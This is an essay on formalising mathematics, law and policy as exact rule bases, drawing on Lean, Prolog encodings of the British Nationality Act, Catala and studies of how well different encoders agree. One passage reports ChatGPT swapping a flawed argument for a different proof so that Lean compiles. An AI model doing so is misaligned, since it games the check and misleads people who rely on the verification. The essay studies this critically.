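# Why a universal knowledge base is hard to state and check when meaning is disputed or changing

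## Why mathematics and programming languages can write down their knowledge bases

A universal knowledge base, or exact base, is the complete set of accepted facts and inference rules for a domain, against which anyone could judge any claim about that domain. Mathematicians and designers of programming languages can write one down. Law, policy and everyday language are harder, because many of their terms are unclear, disputed or changing, and even exact rules can have consequences that are hard or impossible to work out.

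*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) defines a knowledge base as a domain of possible claims, a set of accepted facts, a set of rules, and a date. Each rule leads from premises to a conclusion, and an axiom is a rule with no premises. Applying the rules to the facts until nothing new comes out gives the closure, which is everything that can be derived from the base. A claim has one of four statuses, because the base may derive the claim only, its negation only, both, or neither. The format covers grammars and databases as well as proof systems, and the paper's running example is an app that helps people prepare a passport renewal. But Alglave and Cousot state explicitly that the framework does not recover meaning from prose, so whoever applies it must first write the base down.

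Mathematicians and designers of programming languages can do this for fairly mundane reasons. A mathematical term has only the meaning its definition gives it. Every word in a definition is either defined itself or belongs to a short list of primitives. And a small program can check each step of an argument without understanding what the argument is about.

### One theorem in Lean

Lean is a programming language that doubles as a proof checker. Mathematicians use it largely because of its library, Mathlib, which by the count of Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, runs to over two million lines and covers most of undergraduate mathematics and a good part of what graduate students learn. A very small theorem is enough to show the parts:

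```
import Mathlib

def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem odd_square (n : Nat) : odd n → odd (n * n) := by
  intro ⟨k, h⟩
  exact ⟨2 * k * k + 2 * k, by subst h; ring⟩
```

The `def` line defines a natural number n as odd if there is some k with n = 2k + 1. Anything else a reader associates with oddness, such as the last digit or the item left over after pairing, can be used only once someone has derived it from this line. The library also defines the symbols on the right. An undefined word produces an error message because Lean does not infer its meaning from context, whereas people routinely do this with ordinary words.

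The `theorem` line is the statement that if n is odd, so is n times n. The two lines under it are the proof. They take the k for which n = 2k + 1 and use 2k² + 2k as the corresponding number for the square. The command `ring`, which handles algebraic identities, then proves the remaining equation, (2k + 1)(2k + 1) = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1.

Lean's users don't have to trust `ring`, which is itself a complicated program. Every such command, called a tactic, has to output a full proof in Lean's core language. A separate component, the kernel, then checks each step of that proof against the rules of the logic. According to the Lean reference manual, the kernel only checks proofs, so a bug in a tactic cannot make a false theorem pass.

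Logicians also know with unusual precision how Lean's rules compare with standard set theory. Earlier work by Benjamin Werner and Mario Carneiro compared Lean's logic with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, plus an assumption that infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals" (extremely large infinite sets) exist. It showed that if either system is free of contradiction, so is the other. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) goes further, proving that the two systems prove exactly the same formulas of second-order arithmetic, a language for talking about whole numbers and sets of them. Two descriptions of the base, written by different people for different purposes, therefore agree on which statements are provable across a large part of mathematics.

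Users may add axioms of their own. The manual warns that an added axiom can prove falsehoods and that Lean has no way to check whether new axioms are consistent. But the additions stay visible, because a one-line command prints every axiom a proof rests on. The small website Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* has a nice example of how fine-grained this is: the same one-line proof about even remainders rests on two axioms under Lean 4.35.0 and on three under 4.36.0, because the newer release reaches one library fact by a different route. The theorem means what it meant before. (An exact base need not settle every claim, by the way. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof, and their status is then "neither".)

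### When the checker makes a mistake

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd N with 3N + 1. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), traces the failure to two unrelated bugs. The kernel skipped a check on one kind of definition, and a week-old version of nanoda let through the same expression that the kernel never inspected. The developers pushed a fix an hour after they received a reduced version of the problem.

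This looks bad for exactness, but I think it mostly isn't.

This is less of a problem for exactness than it seems, because the rules of the logic exist apart from any program that applies them. Nobody had to argue about whether Kumar's proof ought to count. However, Lawrence Paulson, who built the rival proof assistant Isabelle, complained in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that systems of Lean's type put too much into the kernel. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel let through.

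The developers responded by proving things about the checker as well. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, and it checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. Some circularity remains, since the proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and the official kernel checked the proof. Still, con-leche was the tool people used when an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, as its author recounts in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026).

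### Programming languages and controlled English

A programming language has a formal semantics when its designers give a rule for what each construct does. Take the loop `while b do c`. If the condition b is false in the current state of memory, the loop ends and memory is unchanged. If b is true, the machine runs c and then starts the same loop again from the new state. Those two rules, each with premises and a conclusion, are the whole meaning of `while`. The English word has other uses, as in "while you are out, buy milk", where it means "during the time that" and implies no repetition. Not every programming language is defined by formal rules; the official standard for C is in English prose and deliberately leaves the effect of some programs open.

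Formal rules make it possible to prove that a program behaves as it should on every input, whereas testing checks only some inputs. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean*, a talk at the University of Minnesota, that a general-purpose AI model translated the C compression library zlib into Lean, ran it against the test suite, and then proved the code correct for all inputs. The proof covers the Lean version, whose match with the C original was checked only by the tests.

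Researchers at the University of Zurich developed Attempto Controlled English as a specification language that looks like ordinary English but allows only one reading per sentence. In everyday use, "a customer inserts a card with a code" could mean that the card bears a code or that the customer uses a code to insert it. Attempto always attaches such a phrase to the verb, so here the customer uses the code to insert the card. A writer who means that the card bears a code has to write "a card that carries a code". A similar rule determines what each pronoun refers to. A program can then turn each sentence into one formula.

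The drawback is that the writer must know the rules, since a sentence can look natural and mean the wrong thing. The rules also make only the structure exact. "Card" and "customer" become undefined symbols, so unless someone adds definitions, the formula doesn't determine whether a payment app on a phone is a card.

### Between the formula and the prose

Joosten and Montoya García (2024) conclude that rigour is available only between a formal language and its formal meaning, and that the links from there to prose and to the world rest on trust and common sense. Their paper, *Le Nozze di Giustizia*, illustrates this with a traffic rule: if you drive in an industrial area and it rains, your maximum speed is 35 km/h. If P is driving in an industrial area, Q is rain, and R is a speed of at most 35 km/h, the rule becomes "if P and Q, then R". A logician can prove that nobody breaks this rule when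 Q is false. A GPS receiver can show whether P is true, and a speedometer can show whether R is true. But someone has to judge whether fine droplets hanging in the air count as rain, and the formula works with either answer.

Mathematics has the same gap, though it is usually narrower. According to its reference manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement anyone intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on Kevin Buzzard's blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a small example. Someone trying to state Fermat's Last Theorem might write that no natural numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but its natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and is not Fermat's.

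Anyone competent in Lean would spot that one. Taylor found that about ten hours of classes were enough to prepare someone to check that Lean code matched their own papers. Other statements are much harder to check. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but the statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the ones for the sporadic groups. The best evidence that the statement is right is that it turned out to be provable.

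Sometimes the code and the paper concern different claims. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, and of 290 results with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always stated the main theorem, so these cases are less a count of errors than a warning that "checked in Lean" may not refer to a paper's main theorem.

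### Right theorem, different argument

Even if the statement matches, the written proof can still be wrong, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. They took the true claim that the polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 satisfies p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1, and wrote a bad proof that factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The factorisation is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. They then asked ChatGPT to turn this argument into a Lean proof that compiles.

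ChatGPT returned a proof that compiles. The proof uses the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), where the square is never negative and the other factor is nonnegative for x ≥ −1. This is better mathematics than the original argument, but it doesn't check that argument, because Lean accepted a different one. Any proof that Lean accepted would satisfy the request, which gave a model facing a broken argument a strong incentive to replace it.

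The same thing happened in research mathematics. OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time, and published a long paper with a Lean formalisation. One lemma in the paper concerns a function F on a torus (a square whose opposite edges join up) and the function N⁻¹F whose rate of change in a fixed direction is F. It bounds the first m derivatives of N⁻¹F by the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest theorem that Bastounis and colleagues could find in the Lean code bounds them by the first m + 5.

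The Lean code needs an extra derivative because it sums the same series differently. Both arguments break F into waves of frequency k. Undoing N can multiply a wave by about |k|, and each controlled derivative of F improves the bound by a factor of 1/|k|. In the paper, four extra derivatives leave terms of size about 1/|k|³. That is enough in two dimensions, since the number of frequencies near size r grows like r and the sum of r · 1/r³ converges. The Lean code uses one derivative to offset the factor from undoing N, then applies a general-purpose lemma that uses four more and sums terms of size 1/|k|⁴. So it needs five and proves a weaker bound.

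This difference doesn't matter for the theorem, which Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean proves. F in this lemma is smooth, meaning that it has derivatives of every order, so requiring one more is hardly a burden. They dispute the inference from "the Lean proof compiles" to "the written proof is correct", without claiming that the lemma in the paper is false. A second example, in which the paper and the code use different inequalities to bound the same pressure term by different quantities, supports them. Two examples don't show how often this happens, but specialists in formalisation had a similar impression of OpenAI's later release. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) report that many of its prose and Lean versions diverge, some subtly and some significantly. They also think there is little doubt about the Navier–Stokes result, even though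 they find most of the written proof incomprehensible.

For a knowledge base, a changed statement is a worse problem than a changed proof. The polynomial claim belongs to the closure whichever factorisation someone had in mind, so changing the proof doesn't affect its status. But if the statement changes, the status one has learned belongs to a different claim.

Bastounis and colleagues also give an example of this. A textbook defines n as the least natural number for which a certain equation has no solution, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. Suppose the equation is x + y = n. It has a solution for every n, namely x = n and y = 0, so there is no least number without one, and r does not exist either. But Lean's function for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. Lean therefore takes n to be 0 and r to be 1, and accepts the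 identity. This is correct by Lean's definitions, but a human reader would say that the sentence is about nothing. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve all cases of this type.

The results can be poor when AI translates whole books. Meta announced in spring 2026 that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI models doing most of the checking that the code kept the meaning of the text. Meta said that 56% of the target statements in one of the books had been formalised. Jack McCarthy, one of the Lean users who went through the files, could not find any statement from that book without a fatal error, even though all of that code had compiled.

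### Mathematical terms before their definitions

The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued in *Proofs and Refutations* that mathematics did not start with sharp concepts that only needed writing down. The work is a classroom dialogue from the 1960s, with the real history in its footnotes, about Euler's formula for polyhedra: vertices minus edges plus faces equals 2. A cube fits the formula, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hole inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

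Nobody had settled whether a hollow cube is a polyhedron, because nobody had needed to. Some of the characters in Lakatos's dialogue reject Euler's formula because of it, while others say that a polyhedron was always meant to be a surface and that the hollow cube is two of them. Then someone produces two tetrahedra that share an edge, which give 6 − 11 + 8 = 3 instead of 2, and the formula's defenders add a clause to the definition about how many faces may meet at an edge. Those who defend each repair think it states what the word had meant all along. The dialogue makes it hard to believe that "polyhedron" had a precise meaning in Euler's day, though it is only one case and Lakatos tidied the history to make a better argument.

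Stewart Shapiro made a similar case for "computable" in a 2006 essay, *Computability, Proof, and Open-Texture*. A term has open texture if, however carefully it is defined, it may meet a case its definition does not settle. Before the 1930s mathematicians spoke of procedures one could carry out mechanically, but usage had not fixed whether a procedure counts if it would need more paper than there is, or more time than anyone has. Alan Turing's definition allows unlimited amounts of both. Shapiro sees this as partly a decision, and thinks it would not have been a mistake to make the term precise in a different way. Kurt Gödel thought instead that the precise concept had been there from the start and that Turing was the first to see it clearly. Several quite different definitions from the 1930s turned out to pick out the same functions, which supports Gödel's view, though Shapiro can answer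 that they all assumed unlimited time and paper.

Mathematicians are still adjusting their concepts. Avigad and colleagues say that one of the pleasures of formalising by hand is finding better versions of one's concepts along the way. Textbooks differ even on whether 0 is a natural number, which is a matter of convention.

If Lakatos and Shapiro are right, much of the contrast with law is one of degree, not kind. Mathematical terms also had unclear boundaries, and people settled them by choosing. Some legal terms are already about as exact as anyone could want, such as the 35 km/h in the traffic rule.

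One difference that does not seem to shrink, however, is that mathematicians can keep competing definitions, since a new one just adds another concept. When they disagreed about polyhedra, they could keep every answer. Euler's formula holds for convex solids, other shapes have other totals, and the total itself became an object of study called the Euler characteristic. But a court deciding whether drizzle is rain must either impose a driver's fine or cancel it. It can't answer that the driver was speeding in one sense of "rain" and not in another, and its decision will bind people who took the word differently.

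## Turning a sentence of law or policy into a rule

The 35 km/h traffic rule was easy to turn into a formula because it has two conditions, one consequence and no exceptions. Most sentences in a statute or policy manual need more work. Someone has to decide how the words group together, choose the predicates (symbols that stand for phrases like "is a citizen" or "is a parent of"), follow references to other sections, and work out how to write the exceptions. The text doesn't settle some of these choices, so two careful people can turn the same law into different knowledge bases.

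### One sentence, several formulas

Take a made-up provision: "A child of a citizen or a settled person who is under 18 may register." A settled person, roughly, is someone who lives in the country with no time limit on their stay. Perhaps the provision is about children under 18 who have a parent of the right kind:

```
Child(x, y) ∧ (Citizen(y) ∨ Settled(y)) ∧ Under18(x)  →  MayRegister(x)
```

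Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and the rule holds for every x and y. But perhaps it is about two groups of people, namely children of citizens, whatever their age, and settled people under 18:

```
(Child(x, y) ∧ Citizen(y)) ∨ (Settled(x) ∧ Under18(x))  →  MayRegister(x)
```

A 30-year-old woman whose mother is a citizen may register if the law covers two groups, but not if it covers only children under 18. A ten-year-old girl who is not settled, but whose father is, may register only under the second reading if neither parent is a citizen.

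English grammar allows at least three more readings, including one in which the parent has to be under 18. People discard that reading without noticing because they know that parents are usually adults, but a program that follows only the grammar will keep it.

Drafters have ways of avoiding this. Section 1(1) of the British Nationality Act 1981 follows the words "his father or mother is" with two lettered lines, one for British citizens and one for people settled in the United Kingdom, so both lines clearly describe the parent. But drafters don't always succeed. In *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), the US Supreme Court had to interpret a list of earlier offences that trigger a longer sentence: "aggravated sexual abuse, sexual abuse, or abusive conduct involving a minor or ward". Lockhart's earlier victim was an adult. Two justices attached "involving a minor or ward" to all three items,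 but six attached it only to the last, so the longer sentence applied.

A text with ten independent ambiguities, each with two possible meanings, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 readings. Context rules out most of them, and many of the rest never give different results in a real case. But someone who writes the text as a single formula has made all ten choices, possibly without noticing any of them.

Small words and time expressions are also hard to translate into rules. *When logic lays down the law* (Jespersen, de Almeida Borges and colleagues, 2018) examines an EU regulation on truck drivers' hours, which software enforces using data from recording devices in the cab. Logicians usually translate "A unless B" as "if not B, then A". This makes it equivalent to "B unless A", because "if not B, then A" is logically equivalent to "if not A, then B". But "you may drive on unless you are due a rest" and "you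 are due a rest unless you may drive on" hardly mean the same thing.

The regulation also defines a week as running from Monday at 00:00 to Sunday at 24:00, although some of its provisions need the ordinary sense of any 168 consecutive hours. An event that runs every Sunday from 23:30 to 00:30 on Monday is weekly in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't fall within a single week under the regulation's definition. The software must still handle such an event, and Jespersen and colleagues conclude that programmers, not legislators, end up deciding what is lawful.

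### Montague's grammar and the dictionary

English can still be treated formally. The logician Richard Montague wrote in 1970 that he saw "no important theoretical difference" between natural languages and the artificial languages of logicians. He supported this with grammars for fragments of English in which every rule for combining words comes with a rule for combining their meanings. Such a grammar can build "every student reads a book" in two ways. One produces a formula that is true only if there is a single book that all the students read, and the other produces a formula that is true even if each student reads a different one.

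A Montague grammar can produce one formula for each reading of the registration sentence, but it doesn't determine which one to use, because that depends on what the drafters were trying to do.

Montague grammar also leaves most words undefined. Montague gave full definitions for logical words such as "every" and "the", but an ordinary word like "walk" becomes a symbol that only has to pick out some set of individuals in each possible situation. He added a few axioms that connect words, for example that seeking something is trying to find it. Richmond Thomason, who edited his papers, thought that explaining how "walk" differs from "run" was a job for a dictionary, and that writing a dictionary takes considerable knowledge of the world. A Montague grammar would also turn "settled" into a symbol, which would leave open whether a student on a four-year visa is settled. Users of Attempto Controlled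 English had the same problem with "card".

### When two claims share a symbol

Encoders also have to decide which phrases get the same symbol. If one section uses "resident in the UK" and another uses "living in the UK", and the encoder gives each phrase its own symbol, a rule about residents will never apply to someone recorded as living there. Giving phrases with different meanings the same symbol is worse, because it connects rules that should be separate.

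Alglave and Cousot show this with the picture in their passport example. There are two rules:

```
observed → candidate
checked  → usable
```

If the app has observed a picture, the picture is a candidate. If the picture has passed its check, it is usable. Nothing follows about whether an unchecked picture is usable. Now suppose that the interface records both "candidate" and "checked" as "picture present":

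```
observed → present
present  → usable
```

Every picture the app has observed is now usable, whether or not anyone checked it.

Alglave and Cousot give a test for this, which they call stability. An original rule passes if, whenever its premises are replaced with claims that the merged version treats as the same, the original rules still derive its conclusion or something that the merged version treats as the same as that conclusion. In the example, the rule about usable pictures fails when "candidate" replaces "checked", because the original rules derive nothing further from "candidate". They prove that a merge adds no new kinds of conclusion, whatever facts one starts from, exactly when every rule passes.

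Even a merge that passes the stability test can create a contradiction. Suppose the base records a clear scan as usable and a blurred scan as not usable. These facts don't conflict, but if the app stores both scans as the same thumbnail, the merged base records the thumbnail as usable and as not usable, so the claim that it is usable has the status "both". The merge still passes the stability test because no rule in the example mentions either scan. Anyone who finds the contradiction later could easily blame the official guidance.

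Some predicates can be merged without harm. If two different checks both establish that a picture is usable, and people will only ask whether it is usable, one predicate can cover both checks. The right set of predicates therefore depends on the questions people will ask. A universal knowledge base has to serve as a standard for any claim in its domain, so the people writing it can't know in advance which distinctions are safe to drop.

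Australian welfare entitlements depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. The government's "Robodebt" scheme took a year's earnings from tax records, divided by 26, and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight, in effect merging periods that the law kept separate. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and then went on benefits with no earnings would appear to have earned $1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. The government raised hundreds of thousands of wrongful debts, and the class action settlement was worth more than A$1.8 billion. The design was probably not just a mistake, since *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) cites reviews that attribute it partly to a wish to be tough on welfare.

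A subtle difference between two predicates can change what a rule implies. Jespersen and colleagues repeat an example in which crimes X and Y each carry two years in prison, and someone has certainly committed one of them, but the evidence doesn't show which. If the rule is "whoever committed X gets two years", and likewise for Y, it follows that this person gets two years. But a court could not convict them of either crime. The rule needs the predicate "was convicted of", even if the statute uses "commits".

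### The British Nationality Act in Prolog

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986), from Imperial College London, describes the best-known attempt to encode a whole statute. The team used Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and if-then rules. Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in July and August 1983, without expert legal help. The team estimated the complete Act at about 500 rules. A demonstration with around 150 of them ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory.

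Their first version of section 1(1) comes to roughly this:

```
citizen(X) :- born_in_uk(X), birth_date(X, D), on_or_after_start(D),
              parent(Z, X), citizen_on(Z, D).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". X is a citizen if X was born in the UK on date D, D is on or after the day the Act came into force, and X has a parent Z who was a citizen on date D. A similar rule covers parents who were settled in the UK.

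This rule had to change at section 1(3), which concerns people who are not citizens "by virtue of subsection (1) or (2)". To apply that section, a program needs a record of which subsection made someone a citizen, and when. So the predicate "is a citizen" became "acquires citizenship on date D under section S".

"Parent" was harder to encode. Under section 50, a woman is the mother of all her children, but a man is the father only of his legitimate ones. An encoder who used one symbol for both legal and biological fathers would have counted some children as citizens who were not entitled to citizenship. Section 47 also allows children to become legitimate when their parents marry, so a man can legally become a child's father years after the birth. The team had to replace "is a parent of" with "is a parent of, on a given date", and change every rule that used it. Once there were hundreds of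 rules, how easy a change was to make was "largely a matter of luck", and usually depended on whether the team had happened to pick a convenient predicate at the start.

Some provisions depend on other statutes, such as those that turn on whether a person had the right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971. The team could have encoded that Act too, but it was simpler to ask the user. They treated vague conditions similarly, by giving qualified answers such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character".

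Sergot and colleagues saw no alternative to writing the rules by trial and error, since nobody can prove that the rules match the text, and they cited Lakatos on mathematics for this point. They found less ambiguity and imprecision than they had expected, and could usually tell which interpretation the drafters had intended. This is some evidence that the 1,024 readings are mostly a theoretical problem. But it is the builders' own impression, and nobody encoded the Act a second time to see whether the two versions agreed.

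### Exceptions

Legal exceptions fit badly into the kind of knowledge base that Alglave and Cousot define. Alglave and Cousot prove that adding facts to such a base never removes a conclusion. Mathematics works this way, but lawyers often withdraw a conclusion when they learn something new. Section 11(1) of the Act made certain people British citizens on the day it came into force, subject to an exception in section 11(2). If the encoder writes only the general rule and later learns that the exception covers someone, the conclusion that this person is a citizen stays in the closure. Adding a rule that the person is not a citizen only changes the claim's status to "both".

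The encoder can instead add a premise that section 11(2) doesn't apply. But then somebody has to prove that premise for each applicant. If a rule had a dozen exceptions, even the most ordinary case would require a dozen such proofs.

Prolog programmers get round this with negation as failure, which treats "not Q" as true when every attempt to show Q fails. If the program can't show that the exception covers you, it treats you as not covered. This is reasonable when the encoded rules contain every way Q could come about. It is risky when another statute may contain a relevant provision, which Sergot and colleagues admit is notoriously hard to rule out.

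The Act's provision for foundlings shows that the method also needs care. Under section 1(2), officials must treat a newborn found abandoned in the UK as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". The exception can be written as the condition "not (the baby was not born to a qualifying parent)". In ordinary logic the two negatives cancel out, so someone would have to prove that the baby has a qualifying parent, which is practically impossible for a foundling. If each "not" instead means that the program can't prove the statement that follows, then failing to find a qualifying parent counts as showing that there is none, and the baby is not a citizen.

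The rule works if the outer "not" means "cannot be shown" and the inner "not" states a negative fact, that both parents are known and neither qualifies. If the parents are unknown, nobody can show this, and the baby is a citizen. If the parents are found later and neither qualifies, the program would have to withdraw its conclusion. The team found no provision in the Act for taking the citizenship away, and suspected that the drafters hadn't thought of the possibility.

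Defeasible logic instead lets rules conflict and then ranks them. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) gives an example from Australian copyright law. One rule forbids people who don't own the copyright in a literary work from reproducing it. Another permits people to reproduce it if they are dealing fairly with it for research. Both rules apply to a researcher who fairly copies a chapter. The copying is permitted if the fair-dealing rule ranks higher, but if the rules are unranked, no conclusion follows about whether it is allowed. More generally, establishing a conclusion requires a rule for it whose conditions hold. It also requires showing, for every rule that supports the opposite conclusion, either that the rule's conditions fail or that a stronger rule defeats it.

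Ranking the rules lets the general rule stay as the drafters wrote it, with the exception in a separate rule, as in the statute. But someone has to decide the ranking. Lawyers have maxims for this, such as that a specific rule overrides a general one and a later rule overrides an earlier one, but these two conflict when a newer general rule contradicts an older specific one. Ranking also can't account for an exception that nobody wrote down.

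Alglave and Cousot's results about merging depend on conclusions never being withdrawn. They point out that systems in which arguments attack and outrank each other would need their own proofs. An encoder who uses defeasible logic therefore can't apply the stability test without a new proof.

### Leith's objections

Philip Leith, of Queen's University Belfast, attacked the Imperial College work in the *Computer Journal* in 1986. His objection applied to ordinary cases as well as hard ones. He thought the project treated the text of the Act as the law, when there are no clear legal rules to transcribe. A provision's meaning depends on how officials, lawyers and courts use it. A programmer who works from the text alone adds another interpretation and has no authority to impose it.

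Sergot and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They wrote that they had addressed only the mechanical application of rules to individual cases, not legal reasoning in general, and that the new Act was easier to work with because it had no case law. Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot later argued that a program with one fixed interpretation is still useful for routine administration, and that programs for disputed cases could contain several conflicting interpretations.

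The Act's later history partly supports both sides. For births before October 2000, the Home Office treated EU citizens who were using their free-movement rights in Britain as "settled", so it accepted their children as British. In January 2023, in a case brought by a man called Roehrig, the High Court rejected the interpretation behind this practice. That put the citizenship of many adults in doubt, and Parliament quickly passed an Act to confirm it. A Prolog program would have needed its user to enter whether an EU mother was free of immigration time limits, and the Home Office and the court would have entered different answers. Leith would say that the legal question lay in that answer, which the program left to its user. But the dispute did not change the rest of the rule, including the conditions on place of birth, dates and parentage, and the rest of the rule still decides most cases.

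### Catala and Rules as Code

Similar projects followed, mostly in Europe (Tiscornia, 1995, *The Legal Applications of Logic Programming*). The idea has recently returned under the name "Rules as Code". COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, finds no consensus on what the phrase means. It usually covers both translating existing statutes into code and drafting legal text and code together.

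Drafting the law and its formal rules together is more promising, because whoever finds an ambiguity can still change the law. Sergot and colleagues made this point in the 1980s. They heard something similar from Home Office officials who had helped draft the Nationality Act and who saw a demonstration in January 1984.

Catala is a programming language for law that Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented in 2021. A programmer and a lawyer go through a statute together and write the code for each article directly beneath its text. The language lets them give a quantity, such as the amount of a benefit, a general definition and exceptions that override it when their conditions hold. If two exceptions apply at once and neither is ranked above the other, the program stops with an error, so the programmer can't settle the conflict by accident. When Merigoux and his co-authors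 encoded the French rules on family benefits, they found a bug in the official implementation.

In *Programming Languages and Law* (2022), James Grimmelmann discusses M++, a language for French tax computations. The aim is for the program to do what the tax code does, and in the same way, "section by section, clause by clause". A lawyer can then more easily compare the program with the tax code and find what needs changing after an amendment.

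The designers of the programming language Catala proved a result about how its treatment of exceptions translates into ordinary code, but nobody can prove in the same way that a Catala program matches the statute. The headline of Discover's *Programming Language Converts Laws Into 'Provably Correct' Computer Code* could mislead readers on this point. Merigoux, one of the designers, writes in his abstract for COHUBICOL's *Philosophers Seminar 2021* that it is up to the programmer to ensure that the program captures "the letter and intent of the law".

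### When several people encode the same law

If the text determined the rule, people who worked separately would produce equivalent programs. A few researchers have tested this.

In 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti studied speed limits, which look easy to turn into a program. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* explains that speeding is usually a strict liability offence, so a driver's reasons for speeding don't matter. A program therefore seems to need only to compare the car's speed with the limit. The researchers recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and gave the data to 52 programmers, who each independently wrote a program to issue tickets. The limit was 55 miles per hour, according to Beyer (2023) in *Can We Harness AI?*. Some programmers had to enforce the letter of the law and others its intent.

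Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the same data led to different numbers of tickets, from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. A passage from the researchers' paper, quoted in *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), largely explains why. A police officer with a speed gun takes one reading, but the sensor produced a continuous stream, so the programmers had to decide whether ten consecutive readings over the limit were ten offences or one.

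Part of this spread comes from the different instructions, and the programmers didn't really disagree about what "55" means. The speed limit determines whether a car is speeding at a given moment, but not how many offences a journey contains. The programmers had to decide that themselves, whereas police had previously settled it in practice without anyone writing it down. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), a later paper by the same four researchers, argues that some of the inefficiency and indeterminacy of human enforcement is worth keeping.

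In late 2020, Witt, Huggins, Governatori and Buckley ran a closer test, published in 2023. Three legally trained research assistants, who had already encoded law together, translated sections of the Australian Copyright Act into a language based on defeasible logic. In the first week, they worked alone on four exceptions for fair dealing. In the second week, they met for two hours to agree on a list of atoms (basic statements that are either true or false, such as "the work is a literary work"), then separately encoded three other sections. The researchers counted the atoms and rules each pair of encoders shared, as a share of the pair's average total.

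*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* describes a follow-up in which eight law students in Dhaka worked in two groups of four. After training in a fixed method for naming atoms and building rules, the groups encoded some sections with monitoring from the research team and others independently. The table shows the agreement in both experiments, before and after the researchers tidied up or matched expressions that differed only in form.

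| Experiment and conditions | Atoms in common | After tidying or matching | Rules in common | After tidying or matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witt and colleagues, working alone | 4.27% | 39.62% | 0% | 16.85% |
| Witt and colleagues, after agreeing on atoms | 57.64% | 84.86% | 1.01% | 38.72% |
| Dhaka groups, working independently | 46.83% | 58.22% | 18.05% | 37.5% |
| Dhaka groups, monitored | 88.9% | about 97% | 86.7% | about 97% |

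The zero in the top row overstates the disagreement because the comparison was between strings of text. Two encoders counted as disagreeing if they chose different names for the same thing, or if one wrote "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and the other split it into two. Tidying up names and tenses alone raised the agreement on atoms from about 4% to almost 40%.

But some of the differences could affect a case. The exception in section 40 is for "research or study". One encoder made this a single atom, while another kept research and study separate. An Australian court has also considered them separately. Section 40 lists matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a use is fair, and one of the three encoders left out the obligation to consider them.

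The monitored groups' 97% is hard to interpret because the method's designers supervised them. Without supervision, the groups still shared fewer than two in five rules after matching. Both experiments were also tiny, and the encoders worked on different sections under each condition, so some of the improvement may come from easier text. A better measure would be to run everyone's rules on the same few hundred cases and count how often the outcomes differ, which the figures for atoms and rules don't show.

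Agreement wouldn't prove that the encodings were faithful either, since everyone might make the same mistake. Escher and colleagues asked fifteen teams to turn an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into a tool that tells members of the public how the law applies to them. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Even the teams with a law student mostly produced tools that gave incorrect legal advice. The tools tended to present the law as stricter than it is, and the participants did not notice the errors.

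## How accurately language models translate law and policy into logic

Drafting rules by hand is slow and error-prone, so many recent projects use a large language model to write the first draft, a practice known as autoformalisation. The best current models translate tax forms into code almost without error. Researchers have no comparable measure of accuracy for statutes, contracts and privacy law, mainly because each way of checking a formula against its source text misses some types of mistake.

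### From a policy to a verdict

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that companies can use to check what their chatbots tell people about refunds, fees and similar policies. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A later version with the same title, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives a worked example about a park.

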